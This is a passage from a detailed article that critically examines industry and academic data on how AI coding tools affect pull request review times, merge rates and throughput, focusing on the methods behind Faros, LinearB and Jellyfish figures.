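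| Larger changes | Longer review per change, but little difference between pull requests of equal size |
| Weaker drafts | More change requests and more rounds of revision |
| Low-priority or ownerless changes | Long pickup time and few merges |
| Stricter approval rules | A jump at a particular date, including for people who don't use AI |
| Bots | More comments and an earlier "first review", with no necessary change in the time from opening to merge |

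The first two are hard to separate. Volume should mainly lengthen pickup time, but a pull request that needs three rounds of review may wait for its reviewer three times, and LinearB's review time includes the second and third waits. Large changes can also lengthen pickup time because reviewers put them off. *Predicting the First Response Latency of Maintainers and Contributors in Pull Requests* (2023) gives this as a reason to include size when predicting how soon someone will respond. The best check is probably to look at small changes alone, because if ten-line fixes wait twice as long as they used to, their size can't be the reason.

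These explanations are older than AI agents. In *Pull Request Latency Explained* (2021), Zhang, Yu and colleagues found 45 factors in earlier studies of how long pull requests stay open, and assembled 3.3 million GitHub pull requests using data up to June 2019. The factors include the size of the change, the number of other open pull requests and the time that automated builds take. Among pull requests with comments, the time to first response was the most important factor, partly because it counts toward the total.

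Developers' accounts suggest that several causes act together. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 60% said they now get oversized changes more often, and 13% said less often. For changes that the author couldn't explain, 49% said more often and 26% less often. For subtly incorrect code, 40% said more often and 26% less often. These are recollections from one company, and people may blame AI for annoyances they had before.

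He and colleagues used logs to test the weaker-drafts explanation. After the company set its target, pull requests labeled as AI-authored took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than the same author's other pull requests in the same month, after adjusting for size. The number of review rounds was flat, although buggier drafts should have needed more. This is an imperfect test, because one round can involve fixing a typo or rewriting all the code. Human comments rose by about 9%, which He and colleagues read as more engagement from reviewers, but reviewers may also have been asking questions because the author couldn't explain the code.

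An essay published by O'Reilly cites Anthropic's finding that 27% of its engineers' AI-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. The essay argues that some of this work is valuable and some wasn't important enough to do before, yet all of it competes for reviewers' time. Practitioners surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) were more willing to review AI-authored pull requests that had a clear purpose and an identifiable owner. A pull request with neither may sit untouched until someone closes it, and review times based only on merged pull requests would not include it.

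Bots made about 38% of the review entries in the data of He and colleagues, so the researchers started timing at the first human review. The company also moved to automated review. After June 2025, 82% of pull requests got an automated review, whether or not their authors used AI that month. He and colleagues compared AI users with coworkers in the same month, which let them keep this shared change out of their estimate of the effect of AI adoption. Comparing the same team before and after it adopted AI can't separate the effect of adoption from the effect of automated review.

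## The Faros reports on teams before and after AI adoption

Faros has published two reports that compare teams with their own past. The first, from July 2025, is the source of the 98% and 91% figures. The second, *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), covers about twice as many developers and shows a much smaller increase in merged pull requests and a much larger one in review time.

### How Faros calculates its percentages

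Both reports draw on up to two years of telemetry and use nearly the same method. The 2026 report measures adoption by weekly active users, the share of developers who use an AI tool in a given week, and concentrates on teams that rose above 50%. The calculation has five steps:

1. Faros standardizes each metric within each company, so that a company where reviews usually take days doesn't swamp one where they take hours.
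2. It calculates Spearman's rank correlation between the metric and AI use.
3. It keeps the metric only if at least six companies supplied data and the correlation is statistically significant (p < 0.05), meaning that so strong a correlation would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the two were unrelated.
4. For each team, it calculates the percentage change in the metric between the two quarters of lowest AI adoption and the two quarters of highest adoption.
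5. It removes outliers and metrics with too little history.

A rank correlation uses only the order of the values. Suppose a team's AI use over four quarters is 10%, 20%, 50% and 80%, and its reviews take 5, 6, 7 and 30 hours. Both series rise every quarter, so the correlation is 1. It would still be 1 if the last review time were 8 hours. The significance test therefore checks whether a metric tends to rise with AI use. The size of the published percentage comes from step 4, which has no significance test.

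With thousands of teams, even a very weak correlation can be statistically significant. If each of 4,000 teams counts once, a correlation of about 0.03 is enough. The 2026 report doesn't list its correlations or give margins of error for its percentages, so readers can't tell how closely review time follows AI use or how much the change varies from team to team.

### What the two reports found

| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
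|---|---|---|
| Developers | More than 10,000 | 22,000 |
| Teams | 1,255 | More than 4,000 |
| Tasks completed per developer | +21% | +33.7% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +98% | +16.2% |
| Average pull request size | +154% | +51.3% |
| Pull requests a developer touches per day | +47% | +67.4% |
| Median time to first review | Not reported | +156.6% |
| Time in review | +91% | +199.6% (mean), +441.5% (median) |
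| Pull requests merged without review | Not reported | +31.3% |
| Company-level effect | No significant correlation | Not reported |

A 199.6% rise triples the mean review time, and a 441.5% rise makes the median 5.4 times as long.

Faros warns against reading the step from 91% to 441.5% as a trend. It calls the reports "independent cross-sections of the industry, not a longitudinal panel", meaning that each covers a different group of teams at one point in time, and says comparisons between them indicate direction only. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* nevertheless puts 91% and 441% side by side in a table as "Median time in PR review", with the comment "Bottleneck deepening". The 2025 findings label the 91% only as "PR review time". If that was a mean, the matching figure for 2026 is 199.6%.

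The same warning applies to merged pull requests. Faros suggests that the increase is now 16.2% instead of 98% because poor code is clogging review and holding back merges. That's possible, but the two groups may also have started with different levels of AI use. The 2025 analysis could reach back to mid-2023, when few teams used AI much, while the later one starts around spring 2024. A team that already used AI in its "low" quarters has less room for a further increase.

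The two Faros reports are less independent than two studies by separate researchers. Both use Faros's own customers, and their periods overlap by about 15 months, so some teams may be in both.

### Everything else that changed

AI use rose almost everywhere during these years, so a team's high-adoption quarters mostly came after its low-adoption ones. For a team with eight quarters of steadily rising use, Faros in effect compares the first two quarters with the last two, about 18 months later. In that time a team can lose its best reviewers or come under a stricter security policy, and the percentage change includes the effects of any such change.

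The AI tools changed too. In the 2026 data, developers accept 60% of AI-generated code, up from 20% in the earlier data, largely because tools such as Cursor and Claude Code can now apply changes directly. AI agents review 25% of pull requests, up from none. The percentage change in review time therefore combines the effects of wider use, different use and automated review.

The rank correlation doesn't solve this, because any two things that rise over the same two years will correlate. Faros advertises the 2026 report with the phrase "Correlation, not coincidence". Statistical significance makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it can't rule out a common trend.

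A comparison group of teams that didn't adopt AI would help separate the effect of AI from other changes. Suppose review time rises from 10 hours to 20 in teams that adopt AI, and from 10 to 16 over the same months in teams that don't. Review time in the adopting teams increases by 100%, but six of the ten extra hours also appear in the other teams. Such a group is getting harder to find. In the 2026 data, 80% of teams exceed the 50% threshold, and the roughly 800 teams below it probably differ from the others in many ways.

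Ardan Labs' *AI-Generated Code Quality* (2026), an article from a company that trains programmers, calls the findings observational and notes that organizations adopting AI aggressively may differ from others in workload, delivery pressure and engineering practices. Faros compares each team with itself, which controls for differences that stay constant, such as working for a bank, but not for a deadline that falls in the same quarter as the team gets its AI licenses.

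Even so, the FAQ on the 2025 report's web page credits the company's research with "causal analysis", although none of the five steps above isolates a causal effect. Faros also claims elsewhere that it "applies causal analysis to isolate AI's real effect from confounding factors", but that statement is about how it measures customers' return on AI tools, and Faros may well do more for a single customer than for an industry report.

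### Results that fail the filter

The third step removes every metric without a significant correlation, so the remaining metrics make AI's association with engineering work look more widespread than it is. If Faros had tested 40 metrics unrelated to AI, about two would have passed by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain changes as large as those in review time, but the removed metrics still matter for interpreting those changes.

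METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, had run a trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI. In its response, Faros mentioned that its telemetry showed no correlation between AI adoption and the cycle time of tasks or pull requests. This result is not among the headline findings of the 2025 report, and it is hard to reconcile with a 91% rise in review time, since review is normally part of a pull request's cycle time.

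Several explanations could reconcile the two findings. Coding may have become faster by about as much as review became slower, in which case customers wait no longer for a change than before. Cycle time may have varied so much between teams that a real increase wasn't statistically significant. Or Faros may have taken review time and cycle time from different tools.

The 2025 report also found, in limited data, modest correlations between AI use and two signs of better code: fewer "code smells" (patterns that suggest poor structure) and higher test coverage. Neither correlation appears in the 2026 report. They may not have passed the filter, or Faros may have lacked the data or not looked for them.

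The company-level test may have included too few companies to detect a moderate effect of AI on company-wide delivery. If each company counts as one data point, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant with six companies, and about 0.65 with ten. Faros gives the number of teams in its 2025 data but describes the companies only as "multiple", so the power of the test is unknown. "No significant correlation" means that Faros did not detect an effect. On the report's download page, Faros writes that "company metrics remain flat", a stronger claim than the test supports.

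By 2026, Faros was saying that gains for whole organizations had become measurable, citing a 66.2% rise in epics completed per developer. An epic is a large feature that a team plans as a set of smaller tasks. The figure is still per developer, so it does not repeat the company-level test, and it depends on how teams divide their work. Completed tasks rose by only 33.7%, so some of the gain could come from smaller epics. If all tasks belong to epics, the average epic now contains about 20% fewer tasks.

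### Averages of percentages

Step 4 produces one percentage for each team. Faros then combines thousands of these into a single figure, but its description of the method doesn't explain how. If it takes a plain average, teams that start from a low value can dominate the result.

| Invented example | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A's review time | 1 hour | 6 hours | +500% |
| Team B's review time | 20 hours | 22 hours | +10% |
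| Average of the two percentages | | | +255% |
| Combined hours | 21 hours | 28 hours | +33% |

Both figures are arithmetically correct. The 255% is the average team's percentage change, and the 33% is the change in total hours. A reader who sees "review time up 255%" will probably think total hours rose by that much, which overstates the increase by a factor of almost eight.

Percentage changes are also lopsided, because a review time can rise by any percentage but can't fall by more than 100%. If one team goes from 2 hours to 8 (+300%) while another goes from 8 to 2 (−75%), the average change is +112.5%, even though the two teams' average review time is still 5 hours. Removing outliers reduces these effects, but Faros gives no cutoff.

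Averaging percentage changes across teams could help produce the AI productivity paradox. Suppose a company has two teams. One goes from 2 merged pull requests a week to 6, a rise of 200%, and the other goes from 50 to 48, a fall of 4%. The average rise is 98%, but the company's total goes from 52 to 54, a rise of about 4%. An analyst would find that teams had nearly doubled their output and that the gain had disappeared at company level, even though there was no bottleneck. There is no evidence that Faros's data look like this, but pull requests add up across teams, so a near-doubling that disappears in the company's totals needs some explanation of this kind.

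The code churn figure suggests that extreme teams influence the 2026 averages. Faros defines churn as lines deleted divided by lines added, and says it rose by 861%, to 9.6 times its earlier level. After such an increase, a team that used to delete more than about 10 lines for every 100 it added would now delete more than it adds. Some teams may be using AI to clear out old systems, which is one of Faros's explanations, but it is hard to believe that most software teams are shrinking their code.

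The review figures are also hard to interpret without starting values. A rise of 441.5% could take a median review from 20 minutes to 1 hour and 48 minutes, or from one day to nearly five and a half. Few people would mind the first. The median rose more than the mean, which suggests that quick reviews slowed proportionally more than long ones, and even a small delay is a large percentage increase for a quick review.

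### Review time from ticket systems

According to the 2026 report, all its workflow timings except lead time come from work-management systems such as Jira, including the time to first review and the time in review. If these timings are based on ticket status, their accuracy depends on how accurately teams update their tickets.

AI adoption could itself make these records less accurate. Developers in the data touch 67.4% more pull requests a day, and someone handling more of them may update the board less promptly. Every recorded stage would then lengthen, even if reviewers behaved the same way. Faros found that every stage it timed did lengthen. The average time a task spends in progress rose by 225.2%, a larger increase than in average review time, and time in testing rose by 33.7%. Either overloaded teams or neglected boards could produce this pattern.

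A bot's comment doesn't normally change a ticket's status, so AI reviewers are less likely to have created false "first reviews" in these data than in code-host logs. Faros adds that many of the companies send automatic reminders about stalled work and that the delays would probably be longer without them.

Lead time offers a partial check because it comes from version control and deployment systems. It rose by 480.4%, but only about 10% of the dataset includes it, and Faros advises caution because teams vary widely. The figure may also exclude review. Faros first defines lead time much as DORA does, which would normally include review, but then describes it as the time merged code takes to be built, tested and deployed, which would not. In a similarly small subset, deployments per week fell by 11.7%.

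### Do the figures fit together?

Little's law implies that if developers merge 1.162 times as many pull requests and each spends three times as long in review on average, about 3.5 times as many are in review at once. The 441.5% figure can't be used in this calculation because it is based on medians, and the law holds for means. Developers touch 67.4% more pull requests a day, so each open one would get attention about half as often as before, as one would expect with a longer queue.

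The bug figures are also consistent. Bugs per pull request rose by 28.7%. Multiplying this increase by the growth in merges implies a 50% rise in bugs per developer, close to the 54% that Faros reports.

The 210% rise per team in completed tasks with an associated pull request is more puzzling, because merged pull requests rose by only 16.2% per developer. If team sizes stayed the same and each task needs its own pull request, both figures can be correct only if no more than about 37% of merged pull requests belonged to such a task at the start. Perhaps teams used to leave many pull requests unlinked to tickets, and AI tools now link them. In that case, much of the 210% rise would reflect better record-keeping instead of more coding.

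The incident figures are the least consistent. Incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, to 3.4 times the earlier level. With 16.2% more merges per developer and the same number of developers, monthly incidents should have risen by almost 300%, but Faros reports 57.9%. All three figures could be true of the same pooled teams only if those teams had lost about 60% of their developers. If the number of developers stayed the same, the reported rises in monthly incidents and merges per developer would imply a 36% rise in incidents per pull request.

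Most likely, the figures come from different sets of teams, or averaging inflated the ratio. A team that goes from one incident a quarter to four contributes +300% to the average, while for a team that starts with none, a percentage change can't be calculated. Either way, the report's claim that the probability of an incident has "more than tripled" for each merged pull request is unreliable. In a later article, Faros repeats the claim in a heading but concedes underneath that the figure "is a ratio, not a probability", because one pull request can be linked to several incidents and not every incident comes from the latest merge. Ardan Labs makes a similar point.

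### More merges without review

Pull requests merged without review by either a person or an AI agent rose by 31.3%. Faros calls this its most urgent finding on code quality before merging. The increase may also reflect limits on how much teams can review.

Faros doesn't give the starting level for the 31.3% increase, so the share of merges that went unreviewed could have gone from 1% to 1.3% or from 30% to 39%. It also doesn't make clear whether the 31.3% refers to the share of unreviewed merges or their number. If it refers to their number, much of the increase reflects the 16.2% growth in total merges, and the share rose by only about 13%, for example from 20% to 22.6%.

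Faros suspects that reviewers can't keep up and doubts that teams decided to skip review. At the company He and colleagues studied, human review became less common as volume grew, which fits that explanation. But some teams may have chosen to merge safe changes, such as documentation updates, without review, and developers may be using AI to build prototypes that nobody else needs to read. Comparing the size and risk of reviewed and unreviewed changes would help distinguish these explanations.

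Skipping review can also raise the average review time. Suppose four of a team's ten pull requests take 1 hour each to review and the other six take 10 hours each, for an average of 6.4 hours. If the team starts merging the four easy ones without review, the average rises 56% to 10 hours, even though no review has become slower. This effect is probably small in Faros's data, where merges without review rose 31.3% from an unknown base, and it can't account for a tripling of review time.

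### Does the code arrive unready for review?

Faros doubts that the larger changes and the greater amount of code to read are enough to explain so large a slowdown in review. It thinks the code is often not ready when it reaches reviewers. AI-written code tends to be well named and consistent with the code around it, which makes its logical faults hard to spot. To find them, a reviewer has to work out what problem the code was meant to solve, and mainly senior engineers do this work. Faros therefore recommends better checks and more context for the AI while it writes the code, and thinks adding reviewers would only treat a symptom.

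Pull request size supports this argument in the 2026 report but undermines it in the 2025 report. In the 2026 data, mean review time tripled while size rose by half, so the time per changed line roughly doubled. In the 2025 data, size rose by 154% and review time by only 91%, so the time per line fell by about 25%. If review time grows in proportion to size, larger changes could account for the entire 91% increase. Faros linked that increase to larger changes and higher throughput in its response to METR. Neither set of findings compares review times for pull requests of equal size, which would test the argument directly.

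Comments per pull request rose by 25% and their average length by 22.7%, but these increases are weaker evidence than they seem. Faros cautions that more code attracts more comments, and that the count includes AI reviewers, which tend to write more. Comments per changed line fell by about 17%. Faros treats the timing data as free from these problems, but larger changes can also make reviews take longer.

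Unready code also cannot directly explain why the median wait for a first review rose by 156.6%, because nobody is reviewing the code during that wait. Reviewers may still be busy with earlier bad code or may put off changes that look unpleasant, but a longer queue would produce the same wait even if all the code were excellent.

Restarts might be the closest measure of work that wasn't ready. A restart happens when a task goes back to "in progress" from a later stage such as review or testing. Restarts per developer rose by 13.8%, less than the 33.7% rise in completed tasks, so there were about 15% fewer restarts for each completed task. This ratio should have risen if reviewers were returning much more half-finished work, unless teams now fix the code through review comments without moving the ticket. Faros has since announced that a newer report found a 66.7% rise in restarts per developer,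 so the pattern may have changed.

All these ratios divide one averaged percentage by another, so they could be as misleading as the incident figures. Still, they show that longer review times alone are not enough to support Faros's explanation.

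## LinearB's comparison of AI and human pull requests

LinearB compares different kinds of pull request, rather than comparing teams with their own past as Faros does. LinearB's 2026 benchmarks report draws on 8.1 million pull requests from about 4,800 teams in 42 countries. At the 75th percentile, pull requests from AI agents wait more than five times as long for a reviewer as those developers write without AI.

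### Long waits and short reviews

LinearB classifies pull requests as agentic, AI-assisted or unassisted. Agents such as Devin or OpenAI Codex open the agentic ones. Developers write AI-assisted pull requests with help from an AI assistant and unassisted ones without "substantial use" of AI, so the unassisted class may still include some AI use.

| | Agentic | AI-assisted | Unassisted |
|---|---|---|---|
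| Pickup time, P75 | 1,055 minutes (17.6 hours) | 496 minutes (8.3 hours) | 201 minutes (3.4 hours) |
| Review time, P75 | 382 minutes (6.4 hours) | 194 minutes (3.2 hours) | 252 minutes (4.2 hours) |
| Size, P75 | 293 lines | 408 lines | 157 lines |
| Size, median | 89 lines | 96 lines | 26 lines |
| Merged within 30 days | 32.7% | Not given | 84.4% |

Most of the delay comes before review starts. At P75, agents' pull requests wait over 14 hours longer for a reviewer than unassisted ones, but their reviews take only about 2 hours longer. AI-assisted pull requests wait about 5 hours longer than unassisted ones, but their reviews are about an hour shorter, even though these pull requests are the largest of the three classes at P75.

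LinearB attributes the long waits to larger changes, unfamiliar code and unclear ownership. Lines, one of the company's founders, adds in *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code* that people hurry to help a colleague who has worked hard on a change but feel no such obligation to an agent. LinearB suspects that the reviews are short because reviewers skim AI-assisted changes for obvious faults, and one respondent to its survey complained of "rubber stamping". Lines also wondered whether AI reviewers speed up reviews by finding little wrong with AI-written code, but LinearB had no data on this.

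LinearB's timing rules could produce part of the pattern, because a pull request that merges without comments counts as all pickup and no review. Suppose a colleague starts reading two pull requests at the same point after opening, and both merge 8 hours after opening. If the colleague comments on the first after 3 hours and never comments on the second, LinearB records 3 hours of pickup and 5 of review for the first, but 8 hours of pickup for the second. If AI-assisted code gets fewer comments, because it is tidy or because reviewers skim it, some of its extra pickup time is really review time. The time from opening to merge would settle this, but LinearB doesn't report it for each class, and readers can't calculate it by adding the P75 values for the two phases.

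LinearB labels the 32.7% merge rate only as "AI", but it attributes the low rate to the lack of a human owner, so the figure almost certainly describes agents' pull requests. The podcast's title applies it to AI-assisted ones. LinearB's merge-rate benchmarks have separate rows for manual and agentic pull requests but none for AI-assisted ones, so the "manual" group, with its 84.4% merge rate, may include them.

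LinearB's review time excludes pull requests that never merge, so the 382-minute figure covers only the roughly one-third of agents' pull requests that merged.

### Different tasks, owners and authors

LinearB warns that its correlations don't show causation, and its own explanations for the low merge rate support the warning. Companies often use agents to clear small items from the backlog, such as an icon that has been slightly out of line for two years because nobody thought it urgent. An agent's fix for the icon may wait for days, but a person's fix might have waited just as long. Comparing the agent's fix with a person's urgent repair to the checkout would measure the difference in priority along with any effect of AI.

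The lack of ownership is partly an effect of using agents. A developer who needs a change usually chases reviewers and answers their questions, but an agent's pull request may have nobody to do this. A company could solve the problem by making a named person responsible for each agent pull request. One organization in the data used Devin heavily and merged AI pull requests at nearly the same rate as manual ones. Merge rates also depend on the tool. In 2025, Devin's rose from April, while Copilot's fell from May.

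The classes also differ in how much older code they change. LinearB's refactor rate is the share of a pull request that changes code more than 21 days old. At the 75th percentile, it is 37% for unassisted pull requests, 22% for AI-assisted ones and 17% for agentic ones. A reviewer has to work out what else depends on old code before approving an edit to it, which might explain some of the longer reviews of unassisted changes.

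LinearB also does not compare pull requests of equal size or by the same author. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) analyzed 64 characteristics of 40,214 pull requests in public projects. They found that the submitter's characteristics were the dominant factor in whether a pull request merged, for both people and agents. If a company's most trusted developers use AI the most, reviews of their pull requests may be short because colleagues trust them.

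In LinearB's data, the 75th-percentile review time of AI-assisted pull requests is 23% shorter than that of unassisted ones. He et al. held the author constant and adjusted for size, and found that reviews of AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer. The two sources use different labels and statistics, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but LinearB's shorter review times might disappear if it also held the author constant and adjusted for size.

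A few organizations could also account for most of the agentic pull requests. LinearB's *The AI engineering productivity gap*, which covers 2.7 million pull requests from February to May 2026, ranks organizations by the share of their pull requests that come from agents. A share of only 4.7% was enough to reach the top 10%, and 0.1% was enough to reach the top 60%.

Suppose company A takes 18 hours to pick up any pull request, whoever wrote it, and company B takes 3.

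| Invented example | Pickup time | Agentic pull requests | Unassisted pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 18 hours | 900 | 1,000 |
| Company B | 3 hours | 100 | 9,000 |
| Average pickup time, pooled | | 16.5 hours | 4.5 hours |

Agents' pull requests appear to wait nearly four times as long, although neither company treats them differently.

The report's merge rates suggest such an imbalance. In its benchmarks, the top 10% of organizations merge more than 71% of agents' pull requests, the next 20% merge at least 61%, and the next 30% at least 42%. Even if the remaining organizations merged none, the average of the organizations' merge rates would be about 32%. The overall rate is barely higher, at 32.7%, so organizations that merge few agents' pull requests probably open a disproportionate share of them. In the 2026 data, the threshold for the top 10% was higher, at 79%, and the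 threshold for the top 60% was lower, at 37%, though the two sets of organizations differ.

A convincing test would assign similar tasks at random to agents and developers, give each pull request an owner, and compare the waits.

### How LinearB decides that a pull request is "unassisted"

In LinearB's survey of engineering leaders, 88.3% of respondents use AI at least a few times a week, so it is hard to see where a large group of unassisted pull requests would come from. Part of the explanation is that this figure is a share of people, and someone who uses AI every day can still write some changes by hand. The survey also appears to be small. Its percentages for frequency of use are exactly what 94 respondents would produce, 83 of them regular users. The chart beside them shows slightly different numbers, which add up to 86.4% and fit 96 respondents. LinearB presents the 88.3% as a rise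 from 71.6% in early 2024, but the earlier figure is the share of organizations that were at least trying out AI tools.

LinearB's comparison depends partly on how it detects AI. Its report defines the three classes without explaining how it sorted 8.1 million pull requests into them, but its help pages describe how the product now classifies work. LinearB's *AI Analytics* identifies agents' work by known agent accounts or by branch names that follow an agent's usual pattern. To detect AI assistance, LinearB first looks for the co-author tag that some AI tools add to commits. If there is no tag, it divides the lines of AI code that a developer accepted that day by the lines the developer committed. If the result is at least 25%, it counts all of the developer's commits that day as AI-assisted.

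Suppose a developer commits 400 lines in a day, spread over two pull requests, and the AI tool reports 100 accepted lines. The ratio is 25%, so all the commits count as AI-assisted, even if all the accepted lines went into one pull request. With 99 accepted lines, none of the commits count unless they carry a tag. Each day starts at midnight UTC, which is 4 p.m. in San Francisco in winter. If a developer there accepts AI code at 3:30 p.m. and commits it at 4:30, the two events fall on different days.

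LinearB may also miss code that someone copies from a chat window, and it misses tools that the customer hasn't connected. Its "Without AI" label therefore means that LinearB detected no AI use. Customers can also change the thresholds, according to LinearB's *Configuring AI Classification Thresholds*, so two companies can label identical work differently.

The report may have used different rules. For another feature, LinearB counts commits as AI-assisted only if they list AI as a co-author, according to its help page. If the report used that narrower rule, the unassisted group would include AI-assisted work from every tool that doesn't list AI as a co-author.

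LinearB probably misses light AI use more often than heavy use. A developer who accepts a few autocomplete suggestions may stay below the 25% threshold, while one who has AI write a whole feature will not. The report would then be comparing heavy AI use with everything else, which could overstate the effect of ordinary assistance. If the misses were random, the measured differences would probably be too small, because the unassisted group would include some AI-assisted work.

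Labelling rules can create differences in size between AI-assisted and other pull requests. Under the rule in Swarmia's *Track AI-assisted pull requests* (2025), a pull request is AI-assisted if at least one of its commits came from an AI tool or from a person who was active on one. If each commit independently has a 20% chance of meeting that condition, a pull request with one commit has a 20% chance of getting the label, and one with ten commits has an 89% chance. Pull requests labelled AI-assisted would therefore be larger on average even if AI had no effect on size.

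How far this applies to LinearB depends on its threshold for pull requests, but one of its results is consistent with this. AI-assisted pull requests are larger than unassisted ones, even though AI-assisted commits are smaller, averaging 273 lines compared with 498 for other commits. This would make sense if AI-assisted pull requests contained more commits.

Older bots such as Dependabot, which open pull requests to update software libraries, could also distort the comparison. The report describes them as non-AI bots but doesn't explain which class they belong to, and LinearB's *AI Tool Detection and Workflow Mapping* lists "automation bots" among its agentic tools. If some of them are in the agentic class, unmerged library updates could be lowering its merge rate. If they are in the unassisted class, one-line updates could be making human changes look smaller.

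### The download page doesn't match the report

LinearB writes on the report's download page that AI pull requests wait 4.6 times as long before review, but that reviewers are then twice as fast. In the report itself, agents' pull requests wait 5.3 times as long, and their 75th-percentile review time is 52% longer than that of unassisted ones. LinearB gives both wait figures on another version of the page but doesn't explain the difference there.

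The download page refers to "AI PRs", while the report separates agentic pull requests from AI-assisted ones. Combining the two classes could produce the 4.6 figure. It would correspond to a P75 pickup time of about 925 minutes, between the 496 minutes for AI-assisted pull requests and the 1,055 for agentic ones.

But combining the two groups can't produce a P75 of about 126 minutes, which is what reviews twice as fast as the unassisted 252 minutes would require. A combined group's P75 always lies between those of its parts, here 194 and 382 minutes. The page must therefore use different data, a different statistic or a different comparison group. Its figures may come from an earlier version of the analysis.

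LinearB's later articles describe these results inconsistently. Pearson (2026), in *8 million pull requests reveal where engineering productivity breaks down*, attributes both the agents' long wait and the 194-minute review of AI-assisted changes to "AI-generated pull requests", but no class in the report has both. According to the summary of LinearB's *AI in software development*, agents' pull requests get faster reviews than unassisted ones, but the table below it gives 6.4 hours for agents and 4.2 for unassisted work. The same article warns readers against merging the three classes into one number.

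### Why agents look faster in public projects

In public GitHub projects, agents' pull requests often merge faster than human ones. Agarwal and colleagues sampled repositories in which both agents and people had opened pull requests, and traced the history of 2,860 of them up to February 2026. In May 2025, the median time from opening to merge was about 20 minutes for agents and 5 hours for people. By early 2026, the medians had risen to 2–3 hours for agents and about 8 hours for people.

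Other studies agree on the direction of the gap but differ greatly on its size. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that the median time to merge changes meant to make software run faster was 0.03 hours for agents and 2.65 hours for people. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster in every quarter, but that the overall difference was negligible.

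The 0.03 hours is less than two minutes, too short for a colleague to find the change and review it properly. Many of these pull requests probably come from people who check an agent's work themselves and merge it immediately. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *On Autopilot?*. They compared AI and human pull requests from the same repositories and periods, and separated AI pull requests submitted by bot accounts from those a person submitted with an agent's help. The table combines their results for contributors with different amounts of earlier code in the project.

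| | Share merged | Average time to merge | Merged without feedback from another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, from a bot account | 55% | 2.4 days | 2% |
| AI, from a person's account | 81% | 0.4 days | 79% |
| Human only | 83% | 3.1 days | 20% |

AI pull requests from people's accounts took much less time than human ones, and most of them merged without feedback from anyone else. Those from bot accounts took nearly as long as human ones and merged much less often, which is closer to what LinearB found. Gao and colleagues didn't control for the type of task and suspect that people use AI for easy changes.

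Many studies can't make this separation. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) notes that AIDev, a widely used collection of agents' pull requests, doesn't distinguish agents that act on their own from those that a person calls on. Agents are likely to look faster in a sample that contains more of the second kind.

Many companies don't let a developer merge an agent's work without a colleague's approval. Merging without review has also become less common in public projects. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the share of agents' merged pull requests that had no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026. Over roughly the same period, the agents' speed advantage shrank from more than tenfold to about threefold.

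The human baseline also differs, because contributors to a public project may have to wait for a volunteer to review their code, while company developers can ask a colleague. Gao and colleagues found that human pull requests from people with no earlier code in the project took an average of 3.7 days to merge. Agents' pull requests can merge faster than that and still take longer than those from a company's own developers.

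Whether agents or developers appear faster could depend on the statistic used, even in the same dataset. Suppose six of an agent's ten pull requests merge after 5 minutes and the other four after 20 hours, while a developer's ten all take between 4 and 10 hours. The agent is faster at the median but slower at P75. The public studies mostly report medians, while LinearB gives only P75 times for its three classes.

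## Jellyfish and DX comparisons between companies

Jellyfish's best-known figures compare companies that use AI to different degrees. In a 2025 analysis with OpenAI, Jellyfish reported that going from 0% to 100% AI adoption corresponds to a 113% rise in merged pull requests per engineer per week, from 1.36 to 2.90. Over the same range, median cycle time, measured here from first commit to merge, falls 24%, from 16.7 hours to 12.7. The rise in merged pull requests is similar to the 98% in Faros's 2025 report, but the shorter cycle time is hard to reconcile with the much longer reviews Faros found.

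### The line from 0% to 100%

Jellyfish used data from more than 500 companies. It calculated each engineer's adoption rate as the share of coding days on which the engineer used AI, then averaged the rates across each company. An engineer who codes on four days and uses AI on three of them has a rate of 75%. Each dot on the chart represents one company in one week, with adoption on the horizontal axis and merged pull requests per engineer on the vertical axis. Trend lines are usually fitted by least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the dots. The 1.36 and 2.90 are the heights of Jellyfish's trend at the left and right edges of the chart.

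A line fitted to weekly data from different companies can slope upward even if no company changes. For example, a hypothetical bank with 20% adoption might merge 1.5 pull requests per engineer every week, while a hypothetical start-up with 80% adoption merges 2.5. The line through their data would rise 143%, from 1.17 at zero adoption to 2.83 at full adoption, although neither company's rate has changed. Another year of the same data would add 104 points, 52 for each company, without changing the line.

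Jellyfish nevertheless describes the results as a forecast for a single company. It writes that "an average company can expect" its median cycle time to drop by four hours. In *What Data from 20 Million Pull Requests Reveal About AI Transformation*, Arcolano, Jellyfish's head of research, tells companies to expect their throughput to double if they go from no AI use to full adoption.

The chart includes some change within companies. According to Arcolano, the median company's adoption rate rose from about 22% in the summer of 2024 to nearly 90% in 2025, so dots on the right of the chart also tend to be later. The trend therefore mixes differences between companies with other changes over that year, including the arrival of better AI models. An analyst could separate them by giving each company and each week its own baseline.

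The ends of the trend line, at 0% and 100% adoption, also lie beyond much of the original data. Jellyfish's *Better Code, or Just Bigger*, a follow-up on pull request size, gives an average adoption rate of 12.3% for the lowest quarter of companies and 71.5% for the highest. (It also describes the highest quarter as having 75–100% adoption, which can't be right if the average is 71.5%.) If the throughput trend is a straight line, throughput would be 1.55 pull requests per week at 12.3% adoption and 2.46 at 71.5%, an increase of 59% instead of 113%. The fall in cycle time would be 15% instead of 24%. By the time of Arcolano's talk, high adoption had become common and the trend was still about a doubling, so the later data support the estimate for high adoption. Arcolano remarks that companies with almost no adoption hardly exist any more.

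### Adoption groups in the 2026 editions

Jellyfish now publishes its comparisons in *AI Engineering Trends*, which it updates regularly. The August 2026 edition covers 276,000 engineers, 99 million pull requests and more than 1,300 companies. Jellyfish groups companies by their share of "frequent" AI users, meaning engineers who use AI coding tools at least three days a week. It then compares the groups' weekly merged pull requests per engineer, averaged over three months, instead of fitting a line.

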